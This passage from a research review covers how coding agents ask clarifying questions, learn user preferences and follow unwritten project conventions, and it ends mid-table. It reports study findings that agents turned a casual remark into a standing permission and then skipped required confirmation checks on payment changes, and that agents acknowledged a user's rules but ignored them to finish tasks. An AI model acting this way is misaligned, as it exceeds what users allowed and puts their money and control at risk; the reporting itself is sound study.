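The first term penalises questions that the issue already answers, and the second penalises stock questions that would fit any issue. The third is the share of questions that are answerable, and the fourth gives more credit for asking about categories with high Shapley values. If more than half of a set of questions is redundant or repetitive, the set gets no credit for the later terms. Without that rule, the module could score well on answerability by asking for facts it already had.

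The test used 250 incomplete issues and one round of questions before coding began. GPT-5 supplied the replies from the complete issue.

| Who asks | Success rate (%) | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| CLARITI after the first training stage only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 0.382 |
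| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 | 0.390 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI resolved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, so their success rates are effectively equal, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap in success rate between the incomplete and complete issues. Little more than a third of either model's questions were answerable, or roughly one per issue for CLARITI and two for GPT-5, and GPT-5's second answerable question seems to have added little.

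For an issue about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the fault, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file or were "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program inserts automatically. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI did better by asking none.

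When the researchers removed the answerability reward from training, success dropped to 24.4 per cent. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. The results in the table do not support this very well. GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the weakened module, yet they led to 29.6 per cent success. The module asked a larger share of answerable questions after its first training stage than at the end, but at that stage it reached only 24.2 per cent. Even 24.4 per cent is slightly better than the result of asking nothing. Training for answerability evidently improved the questions, but the share of answerable ones does not explain how.

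### Building whole projects from a short request

New projects leave far more open than bug reports, which come with a working program that limits how far an agent can go wrong. *SWE-Clar* uses 100 tasks that researchers adapted from freelance jobs on Upwork, each of which had paid at least US$4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and a workspace with some relevant files. It can ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes, but only before it starts coding. The researchers then make two copies of the agent's state at that point. One copy builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test to count as a success. The other takes a written exam on the requirements, so the builder can't get hints from the exam questions.

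GPT-6 Astra completed 67 per cent of the projects, the best result among nine models, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 per cent, the worst. For two of the smaller models, the researchers also tried withholding the client and supplying the complete requirements:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna, success rate (%) | GLM-5.3 Flash, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6 | 5 |
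| Incomplete request and questions | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking questions improved the results greatly, and a complete specification added about 30 points more. Part of the improvement from questions comes from how the benchmark tests the software. Its acceptance tests require the program to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, which the agent often has to learn from the client. A real client might accept any sensible format, and then leaving the format unspecified would not be a gap in the requirements.

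Questions fell short mainly because agents stopped asking too soon, though nothing forced them to stop. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 33.6 to 53.7 per cent of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The simulated client answers only what it is asked, so a requirement the agent doesn't think to ask about stays hidden, just as it would be missing from a specification if the author hadn't thought of it.

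Misunderstanding played a smaller part. When the client had fully explained a requirement, 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the agents' exam answers on it were wrong, and another 2.4 to 14.9 per cent were incomplete. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said that the program should reject malformed historical data, but then wrote code that converted an invalid empty input into a valid empty list.

Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 49 to 26 per cent and GLM-5.3 Flash from 39 to 13 per cent. *SWE-Clar* suggests that old assumptions and new answers got mixed up in the agent's context. Agents that can ask later may also ask less at the start, which would fit their lower exam scores. The test covered only two models, so it gives a reason to ask early but doesn't prove that later questions are harmful. In the Upwork conversations behind the benchmark,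 on average 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The rest came up later, some perhaps because the client had seen a draft.

*ICAE-Bench*, by Peng and colleagues, is a second, larger test. An agent must build a program from scratch using a short product request averaging 276 tokens, instead of a full requirements document averaging 6,764. The request omits details such as the interfaces other programs will use, the behaviour in unusual cases, and architectural constraints. The agent may ask a simulated user 16 questions, and the user can reply only with prewritten answers, up to three at a time. If no prewritten answer matches a question, the agent gets a stock reply.

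Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six models, passing 38.2 per cent of the test cases. This figure counts cases, not whole projects, so it can't be compared with the *SWE-Clar* figures. No model produced more than 13 programs out of 480 that passed every case. The agents uncovered between 44.3 and 73.7 per cent of the hidden constraints, and 20 to 29 per cent of their questions matched no prepared answer.

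Neither benchmark breaks down the unasked requirements by kind, but the test results in *ICAE-Bench* suggest which kinds agents miss. All six models did better on the representative examples that a user could supply on request than on the extra cases that the researchers wrote to test boundaries and special conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.5 per cent of the representative examples and 35.5 per cent of the extra cases. For the invoice export, such an agent would probably ask which columns to include but not what to do when a customer has no invoices.

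Allowing more questions didn't reliably raise the pass rate. In trials with GLM-5.1 on 50 smaller projects, raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 lifted the pass rate from 22.9 to 37.4 per cent. With a limit of 24, the agent uncovered more constraints but passed only 34.4 per cent of the cases.

### The same facts as one document

A specification can work better than a conversation even when both contain the same information. Peng and colleagues tested this by attaching every prepared question and answer to the short request, so the agent didn't need to ask anything. Four of the six models still did better with a coherent requirements document. The other two did not, but one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, passed almost no cases in the main experiment. This result gives a reason to write answers back into the specification, as Spec Kit does, though *ICAE-Bench* didn't test that practice.

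Examples that the agent can run seem to help much more. In another trial, GLM-5.1 could get sample inputs and expected outputs by asking, but putting them in its workspace as test files raised its pass rate from 37.4 to 61.8 per cent. The agent uncovered slightly fewer constraints than before, so the gain came from being able to check its work. The final score includes these sample cases, but the agent also did better on cases it hadn't seen. A specification for the invoice export would therefore benefit from three invented invoices and the exact file they should produce.

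Even with complete requirements, the two models in *SWE-Clar* failed 25 and 29 per cent of their projects. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks that an agent running Qwen3-Coder had tried several times each. They could predict success fairly well from fixed properties of a task, mainly how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the repository was. The wording of the request was among the main predictors only for tasks of medium difficulty. Their measures of wording include length, sentence structure and unclear pronouns, but a short, clear sentence can still omit the decision on drafts, so the study doesn't show that missing requirements are unimportant. It does suggest that a better request would make no difference to many of the easiest and hardest tasks.

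### How questions go wrong

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) looks more closely at the questions themselves. The researchers took 750 small programming problems and made three defective versions of each: one without the goal, one without technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. Eleven models and coding agents then questioned a simulated user who followed a fixed script. For example, if the agent asked about the sort order, the user replied that the list should be in descending order.

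Some agents asked good opening questions but did worse over a whole conversation. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, covered 83 per cent of the key points when the researchers judged only its first reply, but 38 per cent over a whole conversation, in which users gave partial answers and sometimes introduced new ambiguities. In conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing technical conditions but covered only 53 per cent of the key points about what the user was trying to achieve. An agent like that might ask the billing owner about date formats and never find out that the export is for an accountant.

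Other agents spread their questions over too many turns. GPT5-Coder usually grouped them in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then realise that it also needed the sort order. To account for this, Li and colleagues define a score that discounts late answers:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in R} \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{turn}(p)+1)}$$

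Here *P* is the set of missing conditions, *R* the ones the agent recovered, and turn(*p*) the turn in which it recovered condition *p*. A condition counts for 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered 64 per cent of the conditions, but the older Qwen2.5-Coder scored lower (0.365 against 0.456) because it took more turns. The researchers chose the discount themselves and didn't base it on measurements of how annoying people find a third message.

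Vague terms are the easiest defect to overlook. When GPT-4o wrote code without clarification, it solved 6.7 per cent of the problems with a vague term, 9.8 per cent of those with a missing goal and 10.4 per cent of those with missing conditions. It solved 89 per cent once the ambiguity was resolved. The differences between the first three figures are small, but they are consistent with what Pu and colleagues found about vague phrases. Asking for a "clean" export in a specification may therefore do more harm than leaving the format blank.

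### Would a real requester answer like this?

All of these experiments on questions use simulated users that have the full answer and keep replying no matter how many questions they get. A real requester may not have decided about drafts yet, or may answer the first two questions and ignore the next ten. Some of the benchmarks' own results support this objection.

Simulated users need help to answer correctly. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model reviewed each reply before the agent saw it, and sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision. About 300 of those first drafts were wrong, even though the simulated user had the complete requirements. Review corrected most of them. Human clients work from memory and have no reviewer, so they will presumably make more mistakes. Some of what these benchmarks attribute to the agent's questioning also depends on which model simulates the user. When Peng and colleagues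 changed that model but kept the prepared answers the same, one configuration of GLM-5.1 passed between 27.4 and 40.7 per cent of the cases.

In other ways, though, simulated users are less helpful than people. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* can't look at a screen or run a command. Asked for a Python version that the issue doesn't mention, it can only reply that it doesn't have the information, while a person could check in a few seconds. The CLARITI experiments count such a question as unanswerable for the same reason, and *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that real users may know more or less than the issue contains. Unlike a simulated user with a fixed document, a person may also volunteer useful information or discover a new need while talking, as some customers did in the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues.

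Asking should also help when the client is a real person who knows the answer, because the benefit doesn't depend on anything peculiar to a simulation. But the benefit may be smaller, since GPT-5.6 Luna's rise from 6 to 49 per cent was measured with a client who had complete requirements and unlimited time, and with tests that rejected any format except the agreed one. A busy owner with a half-formed idea would give the agent less information. That makes CLARITI's three questions more relevant to ordinary work than the unlimited interviews in *SWE-Clar*, although whether even three are worth the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

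## Personal preferences the user has not stated

Interrupting the user is hardest to justify when they have already answered the same question. For example, the billing owner's dislike of new dependencies will matter again in next week's task. An agent that never asks about it will keep adding libraries, but asking every time would annoy the owner.

### Words, working habits and taste

The word "preference" covers three different things. One is what a person's words usually mean. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "normalize" a feature, which is a column of data. The user may want min–max scaling, which fits the values between 0 and 1, or z-scores, which give each value's distance from the mean *μ* in standard deviations *σ*:

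$$x' = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For the values 2, 4 and 9, min-max scaling gives 0, 0.29 and 1, and z-scores are about −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. Code that uses either formula satisfies the request. A colleague who knows that this user always means z-scores doesn't need to ask which to use.

Users can also have preferences about how the work gets done, such as keeping changes small, limiting dependencies, or writing tests before code. Ordinary tests rarely catch violations of these preferences, as with the unwanted library in the invoice export.

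A third kind of preference forms only when someone sees a result. The billing owner has never thought about column order, but opens the exported file and dislikes how the columns are arranged. There was no preference to record before then, so this case belongs with the needs people discover while reviewing work. The other two kinds belong to the person and recur from task to task, so one record can serve many sessions.

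Users may state a preference late even though they had it from the start. In *PersonaCodeBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 100 sessions in which simulated users reveal their preferences as the work proceeds. A student, for example, asks for an explanation after receiving the code. The researchers had fixed every preference before the session started, so an agent that already knew the user could have met many of them without being asked. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed the task and satisfied all the added preferences in 48 per cent of sessions. The rate is probably higher in ordinary work, because the researchers looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve without the personal preferences but not with them.

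### Writing it down or asking again

A personal instruction file is the obvious place to record a lasting preference, but the user has to notice the preference first. The file takes a few minutes to write and uses a little of the agent's context in every session.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested a nearly ideal preference file. From about two months of one developer's transcripts, they extracted 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these into 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debugging files before finishing. The task prompts never mentioned the preferences. Averaged over six models, agents satisfied 31.6 per cent of the checks with no information about the user, and 55.0 per cent with a hand-curated list of 29 rules.

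Agents did no better (54.0 per cent) when given only the relevant rules, so the length of the list wasn't the problem. Some agents acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plan but didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when the researchers specified when each rule applied and what counted as following it, and checked the agent's work against those criteria. These figures come from one user and from preferences that had caused repeated friction, so they don't show how well agents follow preferences in general. They do suggest that agents ignore many of the instructions in a personal file, as they did with instructions they had already received in the session logs.

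Whoever writes the rule must also decide where and for how long it applies. *TellOnce* turns users' corrections into rules automatically. If the user says "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", the system should store nothing, but if the user says the same about "this project", it should store a rule for that project. If a user who usually wants short answers asks for more detail "this time", that preference should stay in place, but a request for more detail "from now on" should replace it.

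Preferences can also go out of date. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed four simulated users of personal assistants through 99 sessions each, spread over four imaginary months, and had each user change five preferences along the way. The assistants' memory systems struggled to adapt. Systems that searched for relevant memories did no better than assistants with no memory. Assistants that kept memory in files chose the right behaviour more often, but they applied work preferences to personal matters and vice versa. These were general assistants, but a developer who works on both a hobby project and a bank's payment system could easily have the same problem.

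Putting a preference in the wrong file can impose one person's wish on a team. If the billing owner adds "no new dependencies" to the repository's AGENTS.md, every colleague's agent will receive it, and nobody can tell from the text whether the team agreed. The user's global file is also risky, because it applies even in projects where the team works differently. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates personal preferences from reusable experience in an agent's memory. Users share the experience, but the system retrieves preferences only for the person who holds them.

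Asking again avoids most of these problems because the answer is current and applies to the task at hand. But it interrupts the user every time, and the user has to be there to reply. The agent also has to notice that a word like "normalize" could mean more than one thing.

### Inferring the answer from earlier sessions

The third option is to let the agent work out the preference from what the same user wanted before. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called CAPA to test this. Its starting point is HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 short programming problems with tests. They adapted a linguistic classification into six ways in which a user might repeatedly leave a coding request unclear:

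| Mechanism | What the user does | What earlier sessions can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-cognitive polysemy | Uses a personal or specialist word for a standard concept | What the word means to this user |
| Structural logic misalignment | Leaves conditions, grouping or thresholds vague | How the user normally intends them, such as per item or per batch |
| Habitual context omission | Treats defaults and formats as understood | Which defaults and formats the user assumes |
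| System-boundary misconception | Assumes the assistant can already see files, logs or a running system | What access the user takes for granted |
| Conversational context misalignment | Says "that one" or "the function above" | Which item the user tends to mean |
| Implicit constraint under-specification | Mentions only the main behaviour | Which validation, safety and edge cases the user expects |

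Only the first row is clearly about personal vocabulary. A phrase like "our format" may refer to a team convention, and a missing edge case may be an ordinary missing requirement. None of the rows covers working habits such as avoiding dependencies, because the benchmark tests only whether the code does what the user intended.

CAPA has 60 invented users. Each combines one of ten personality profiles, such as a junior developer under deadline pressure or a suspicious security auditor, with two of the six mechanisms. For each user the researchers generated ten sessions:

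1. A language model rewrites a HumanEval problem as a vague request in that user's manner.
2. A simulated user and an assistant discuss it until the code passes hidden tests or they run out of turns.
3. A consistency check compares the session with the user's previous one and triggers a revision if the pattern has changed.

That makes 600 sessions. The first five for each user serve as history and the other five as tests, so each model has 300 test sessions. In each test, the model receives the history as plain text, followed by the new request, and has eight turns to ask questions or submit code. A first-attempt success requires working code in the first reply, so a model that starts with a sensible question cannot score one.

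History raised first-attempt success by an average of 15.6 percentage points across 12 models, and eventual success within eight turns by 6.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, rising from 24.3 to 60.3 per cent on the first attempt, although its eventual success rose only from 88.0 to 90.0 per cent. History mostly saved turns on problems the models would have solved anyway. Sessions became 0.81 turns shorter on average.

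Given the complete original descriptions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about nine in ten of the 164 underlying problems on the first attempt, and all of them after feedback from failed tests. The main difficulty in CAPA is therefore the missing information. With the user's history, GPT-5.5's first-attempt success rate ranged from 24 per cent in sessions involving personal vocabulary to 38 per cent in those with vague logic. Every session combines two mechanisms, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either.

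### How much of the gain is personal?

Five solved examples might help a model even if they contain no information about the user. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave three models five sessions from other users. The table shows first-attempt success rates as percentages and also includes three other ways of supplying the user's own history.

| History supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
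|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 15.33 | 18.67 |
| Five sessions from other users | 29.00 | 15.67 | 34.67 |
| Five sessions from the same user | 31.00 | 17.67 | 46.67 |
| Same user, through Mem0 | 11.67 | 9.33 | 18.67 |
| Same user, through A-mem | 29.33 | 11.67 | 22.67 |
| Same user, with a gate | 44.33 | 18.33 | 51.33 |

The user's own history improves GPT-5.5 by 28.67 points and strangers' history improves it by 26.67, so only 2 points, or 7 per cent of the gain, depend on having the right person's sessions. That difference is six sessions out of 300 and could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 gains 28 points from the user's own history and 16 from strangers', and the 12-point difference, or 36 sessions, looks like a real effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro gains little from either. GPT-5.5's eventual success rate was slightly higher with strangers' history (85.00 per cent) than with the user's own (84.33).

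Strangers' sessions may help so much simply because GPT-5.5 asks fewer questions after being shown several sessions that end in accepted code. The examples may also indicate the kind of problem it will be given, and HumanEval has been public since 2021.

The control may also understate the personal part. Each user has two of six mechanisms, so about three in five of the other users share at least one with any given user, and their histories often show a similar kind of omission. The 600 sessions also draw on only 164 problems, so a stranger's history may occasionally include the problem under test, unless the researchers excluded such cases. A cleaner control would use strangers who share no mechanisms or problems with the user.

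### Why memory systems lose the pattern

Mem0 and A-mem are general-purpose memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant, while A-mem organises memories into linked notes. For all three models, both systems did worse on the first attempt than the plain transcripts. With Mem0, GLM-5.2 scored the same as with no history, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored worse than with no history. Xu and colleagues suggest that these systems preserve facts, whereas the useful information is a pattern in how one user's vague requests get resolved. In *TellOnce*, too, agents followed fewer preferences with Mem0 (42.5 per cent) than with the plain list of rules. Searching by topic may be part of the problem, since a user's dislike of dependencies could come up in a session about image uploads and be missed when the task is an invoice export.

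The gate in the table's last row is an extra language model call, made before the main one, that checks the user's history for consistent evidence of how to resolve the new request. If there is any, the gate highlights the most informative earlier session for the main model. Otherwise, it flags what still needs clarifying. The gate raised first-attempt success over plain history by 13.33 points for GPT-5.5 and 4.66 for GLM-5.2, and made almost no difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Eventual success stayed within one point for all three. Xu and colleagues didn't test the gate with strangers' history, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-5.5's improvement comes from the user's own history and how much from prompting the model to answer straight away.

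CAPA's tasks are single functions, with no repository where an agent could look up the answer. Its users are invented and leave things out in the same two ways every time, and the generation process corrects them if they stray. A real person may be less predictable, meaning z-scores in one project and min–max scaling in another. CAPA also leaves out the simplest alternative, a short note in a personal file defining what the user means by certain words.

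Plain transcripts are practical only while they are short. The developer's transcripts in *TellOnce* were roughly a million tokens each, so an agent would need a summary.

### An agent that keeps a profile of the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns summarising to a second agent. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes.) This agent keeps the raw sessions, an analysis of each one, and an overall profile of the user's coding preferences and communication style. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a task, and the second agent updates its records when the session ends.

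The researchers built their benchmark from 15 developer profiles, which they derived from 453 real sessions shared with the developers' consent. Each profile came with 20 past sessions that GPT-5 had reworded to fit it. The researchers paired the profiles with vague versions of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, much as in *Ambig-SWE*. The simulated users followed their profiles. For example, one terse developer answered only the first of several questions, and none once work had begun.

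With Claude Sonnet 4, the two agents together solved 59.7 per cent of the issues, compared with 18.1 per cent for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent.) Letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself was much less useful, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reduced success from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent.

The tests behind the 41.6-point gain come from the original issues and check whether the bug is gone, not whether the agents followed coding preferences. Knowing that a developer likes descriptive branch names can't help to pass them. The gain more likely came from the profile helping the coding agent get missing requirements out of a difficult respondent, for instance by asking the most important question first. The second agent also helps somewhat when there are no earlier sessions to learn from, as on *Ambig-SWE*, where it raised success from 51.9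 to 63.4 per cent.

Satisfaction scores reflect preferences more directly, because the simulated users based their ratings partly on whether the agent had respected their preferences. The average rating rose from 2.57 to 3.62 out of 5. In a check of 30 ratings, the simulated users' scores correlated strongly with those of human reviewers.

The researchers also had 17 professional developers use the system on their own work for three weeks. In 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what the developer probably wanted. Developers accepted 74.1 per cent of them unchanged and another 12.1 per cent after editing. Suggestions did well when a request was moderately vague but had some technical context, and much worse when the system had almost no information. The study had no control group, and the researchers collected no code or conversations for privacy reasons. The acceptance rate therefore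 shows that the suggestions seemed right to the developers, but not that the code was better or that the agent followed the suggestions.

The accepted suggestions included adding tests for a new function and keeping edits minimal. The benchmark profiles contain more specific wishes:

- rebasing instead of merging (two ways to combine lines of work in the version history);
- commit messages that explain why a change was made;
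- environment variables instead of values written into the code;
- one particular tool for checking code style;
- a branch called "develop" as the main line of development.

Several of these are usually team decisions. An agent that learns the last one in one project and applies it in another treats that project's convention as the user's personal preference.

One participant said the system helped "explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations." This suggests a way to combine inference with a personal file, in which the agent drafts a rule and the user approves or edits it before it becomes permanent. The user no longer has to notice the preference unaided, and only has to reject a wrong inference once. Running the second agent on Claude Sonnet 4 added about 17 US cents to a session that otherwise cost US$1.08.

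### When a remark becomes a standing rule

Approval matters because agents tend to write down more than the user said. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent saved a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user doesn't want to be asked before actions such as deletions.

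If *H* is the original conversation and *m* the note, and sc stands for the situations to which each properly applies, a note is too broad when

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

meaning that it covers at least one situation the conversation didn't. By this standard 93.0 per cent of 599 notes were too broad. In a variant, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", and only 32 of 575 notes tied that wish to the task.

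The researchers then gave the notes to agents facing simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1 per cent of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. Agents given transcripts of the same conversations usually skipped the check less often than those given the notes, perhaps because the transcripts showed how trivial the original chore had been.

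An accurate note can still mislead an agent that applies it too widely. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on health, general and coding questions, and eight of them gave stored information too much influence more often than too little. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Agents also make the opposite error. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), they often recalled a preference correctly but failed to act on it.

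Editing the notes carefully is therefore only a partial remedy, and Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it did. The harm also depends on what the preference is. Applying a preference for small changes to the wrong task produces slightly awkward code, but wrongly applying permission to skip confirmation may lead the agent to send money to an unverified account, so it is worth asking for that kind of permission each time.

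## Project conventions nobody has written down

Asking works only if somebody realises there is something to ask, and with a team's unwritten conventions, usually nobody does. The billing team no longer thinks of its helper function for amounts as something to mention, and the request looks complete to the agent.

### Why the question never comes up

Conventions save a team from deciding the same thing twice. A new developer learns them from nearby code or a reviewer's comment, and after that the team stops discussing them. A person writing a request describes what is specific to the task and leaves out the conventions it shares with every other task. That is reasonable among colleagues, but an agent with no record of earlier sessions has to learn the conventions again each time, and it gets the reviewer's comment only after it has written the code.

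The agent also has a plausible default. It can't write the export without choosing columns, but it can write the amounts without realizing there is a choice to make. It finds 123450 in the database and can write that number or divide by 100 and write 1234.50. Either would be normal in plenty of other projects. Pu and colleagues found that cleanly deleting information sometimes led agents to ask, while a vague phrase led them to guess. An unwritten convention leaves neither a missing detail nor a vague phrase for the agent to notice.

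*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that rejected an agent's change because it bypassed the project's own mechanism for serialization (converting data into a form that a program can store or send). Programming languages offer standard ways to serialize data, so an agent has no obvious reason to suspect that a particular project forbids them.

An agent needs a reason to suspect that a project departs from the usual practice. The reason can come from the code, a failed automatic check, or a person who has written the convention down. The agent can't ask about every choice, because almost every line of code involves one that some other project makes differently, and a developer who had to confirm them all would be quicker writing the code alone.

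### Code, checks and people's heads

Conventions differ in how much evidence they leave in the repository. The billing project might have these three:

| Convention | Where the evidence is | Best carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Format amounts with the shared helper | Dozens of calls in the code | A search before writing, backed by a test |
| Keep import statements in a fixed order | The code and the linter's settings | The linter |
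| Never rename columns in the invoice table, because the accountants' own scripts read them | Nowhere in the repository | The instruction file |

A linter is a program that checks source code for forbidden patterns without running it. Many projects run their linter and tests automatically on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration (CI). The table's categories overlap because a team can often write a check for something that is already visible in the code.

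Existing code can mislead an agent about which convention is current, however. Suppose the team replaced its formatting helper last year, but 40 files still call the old one and 12 call the new one. An agent that follows the majority will copy the wrong pattern. Both functions are in the code, but the team may be the only ones who know they are moving from one to the other.

The instruction file is mainly for facts that an agent can't recover from the repository. Writing down the rest takes up context in every session, and the written copy can go out of date. However, an agent that doesn't know a helper exists may not search for it, so a short pointer to its location is useful even though the code contains the full answer.

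### What people change in agents' pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers can discuss, revise, merge or reject. Watanabe and colleagues collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between February and April 2025. For comparison, they collected an equal number that showed no sign of an agent, from the same developers and projects.

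Of the 475 Claude Code pull requests that projects merged, 214 had commits added after submission. The researchers sorted these revisions by purpose. The table shows the five most common purposes, and its last column is recalculated from the researchers' counts.

| Purpose of the revision | Pull requests | Share of the 214 revised (%) | Share of the 475 merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 102 | 47.7 | 21.5 |
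| Documentation | 62 | 29.0 | 13.1 |
| Refactoring | 58 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Style | 50 | 23.4 | 10.5 |
| Housekeeping | 45 | 21.0 | 9.5 |

About one in ten merged pull requests needed a style revision, and about one in eight needed refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). One pull request can appear in several rows, so the rows don't add up to a total.

These figures are only a rough guide to broken conventions. In one style revision, a reviewer removed unused imports and corrected the import order, which a linter can detect. In one refactoring, a reviewer moved duplicated start-up code into a shared module, which may have been a project rule or just what any experienced programmer would have preferred. Other rows contain conventions too. One housekeeping revision changed a version number from 3.0.0-alpha01 to 3.0.0-alpha02, which the project needed for a release and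 the agent had not done.

The figures also don't show that agents break conventions more often than people do. Developers merged 54.9 per cent of the agentic pull requests and 58.5 per cent of the human ones without further commits, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not categorise the revisions to the human pull requests. A revision doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer objected. Claude co-authored revision commits in 88 of the 214 pull requests, so in many cases developers kept using the same tool.

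### Rejections without a reason

A serious breach of convention might get a pull request rejected instead of revised, but maintainers often don't explain their rejections. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason for 67.9 per cent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected bug fixes.

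*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) classifies 562 rejected pull requests by pattern. The largest group, with 228, had received no meaningful human review. Another 142 duplicated other work. Only nine involved an agent that misunderstood or failed to follow a reviewer's explicit instructions.

None of the three studies has a category for breaking a project's conventions. The closest category in Nakashima and colleagues' study is a poor design choice, which accounts for 0.9 per cent of rejected agent pull requests and 5.5 per cent of rejected human ones. That is about five agent and six human pull requests, too few to compare. The researchers also recorded only one primary reason per pull request, so a breach that merely contributed to a rejection would not appear.

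Conventions matter to maintainers, but most breaches probably lead only to a small repair before merging, or to a slightly less consistent codebase if the reviewer misses them. A reviewer who finds a badly named function in a useful change can rename it in less time than it takes to argue about it.

### What developers put in instruction files

Several of these researchers recommend writing down the project's conventions. Watanabe and colleagues suggest putting formatting rules, design principles and architectural limits in a file such as CLAUDE.md. Abujadallah and colleagues would also list approaches the project does not accept. Neither group tested its advice.

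*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) examined the files that developers had written for 12 Python projects. The files averaged 641 words under about ten headings, and ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Eight of the 12 had a section on how the codebase was organised, and four of those went through the directories one by one. Beyond that, the paper found no clear set of shared topics.

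*Agent READMEs* lists architecture among the usual contents of agent context files, although an agent can produce an overview of the directories with a few commands. Much of the space in these files evidently goes to information the repository already contains.

Instruction files are hard to maintain because nothing breaks when they go out of date. In one case from the study by Watanabe and colleagues, an agent changed code without updating the related section on optional dependencies in an installation guide, so a reviewer deleted the section. An instruction file can fall behind in the same way, possibly with worse consequences, because an agent may follow an old rule that a colleague would recognise as obsolete, or find that the rule contradicts the request.

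### Do the files help agents complete tasks?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on tasks from the same 12 projects. Their procedure affects what the results mean:

1. They looked for Python projects with an instruction file in the root folder, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests. From 5,694 pull requests, they kept 138 as tasks.
2. A coding agent wrote a new description of each task, using the pull request, any linked issues and the original code change. For new features, its instructions required a precise specification of inputs, outputs and error handling.
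3. An agent wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the original developers' solution. The researchers reviewed these tests, and in 25 tasks they removed requirements that were too specific, such as the exact wording of an error message.
4. Four agents attempted every task once without an instruction file, once with a file that a language model had generated, and once with the developers' own file.

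For a task *i*, let *Rᵢ* be the repository, *X̂ᵢ* the agent's change and *Tᵢ* the tests. The success rate over *N* tasks is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T_i \text{ all pass on } R_i \text{ with } \hat{X}_i \text{ applied}\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results as percentages. The averages are recalculated from the individual figures.

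| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
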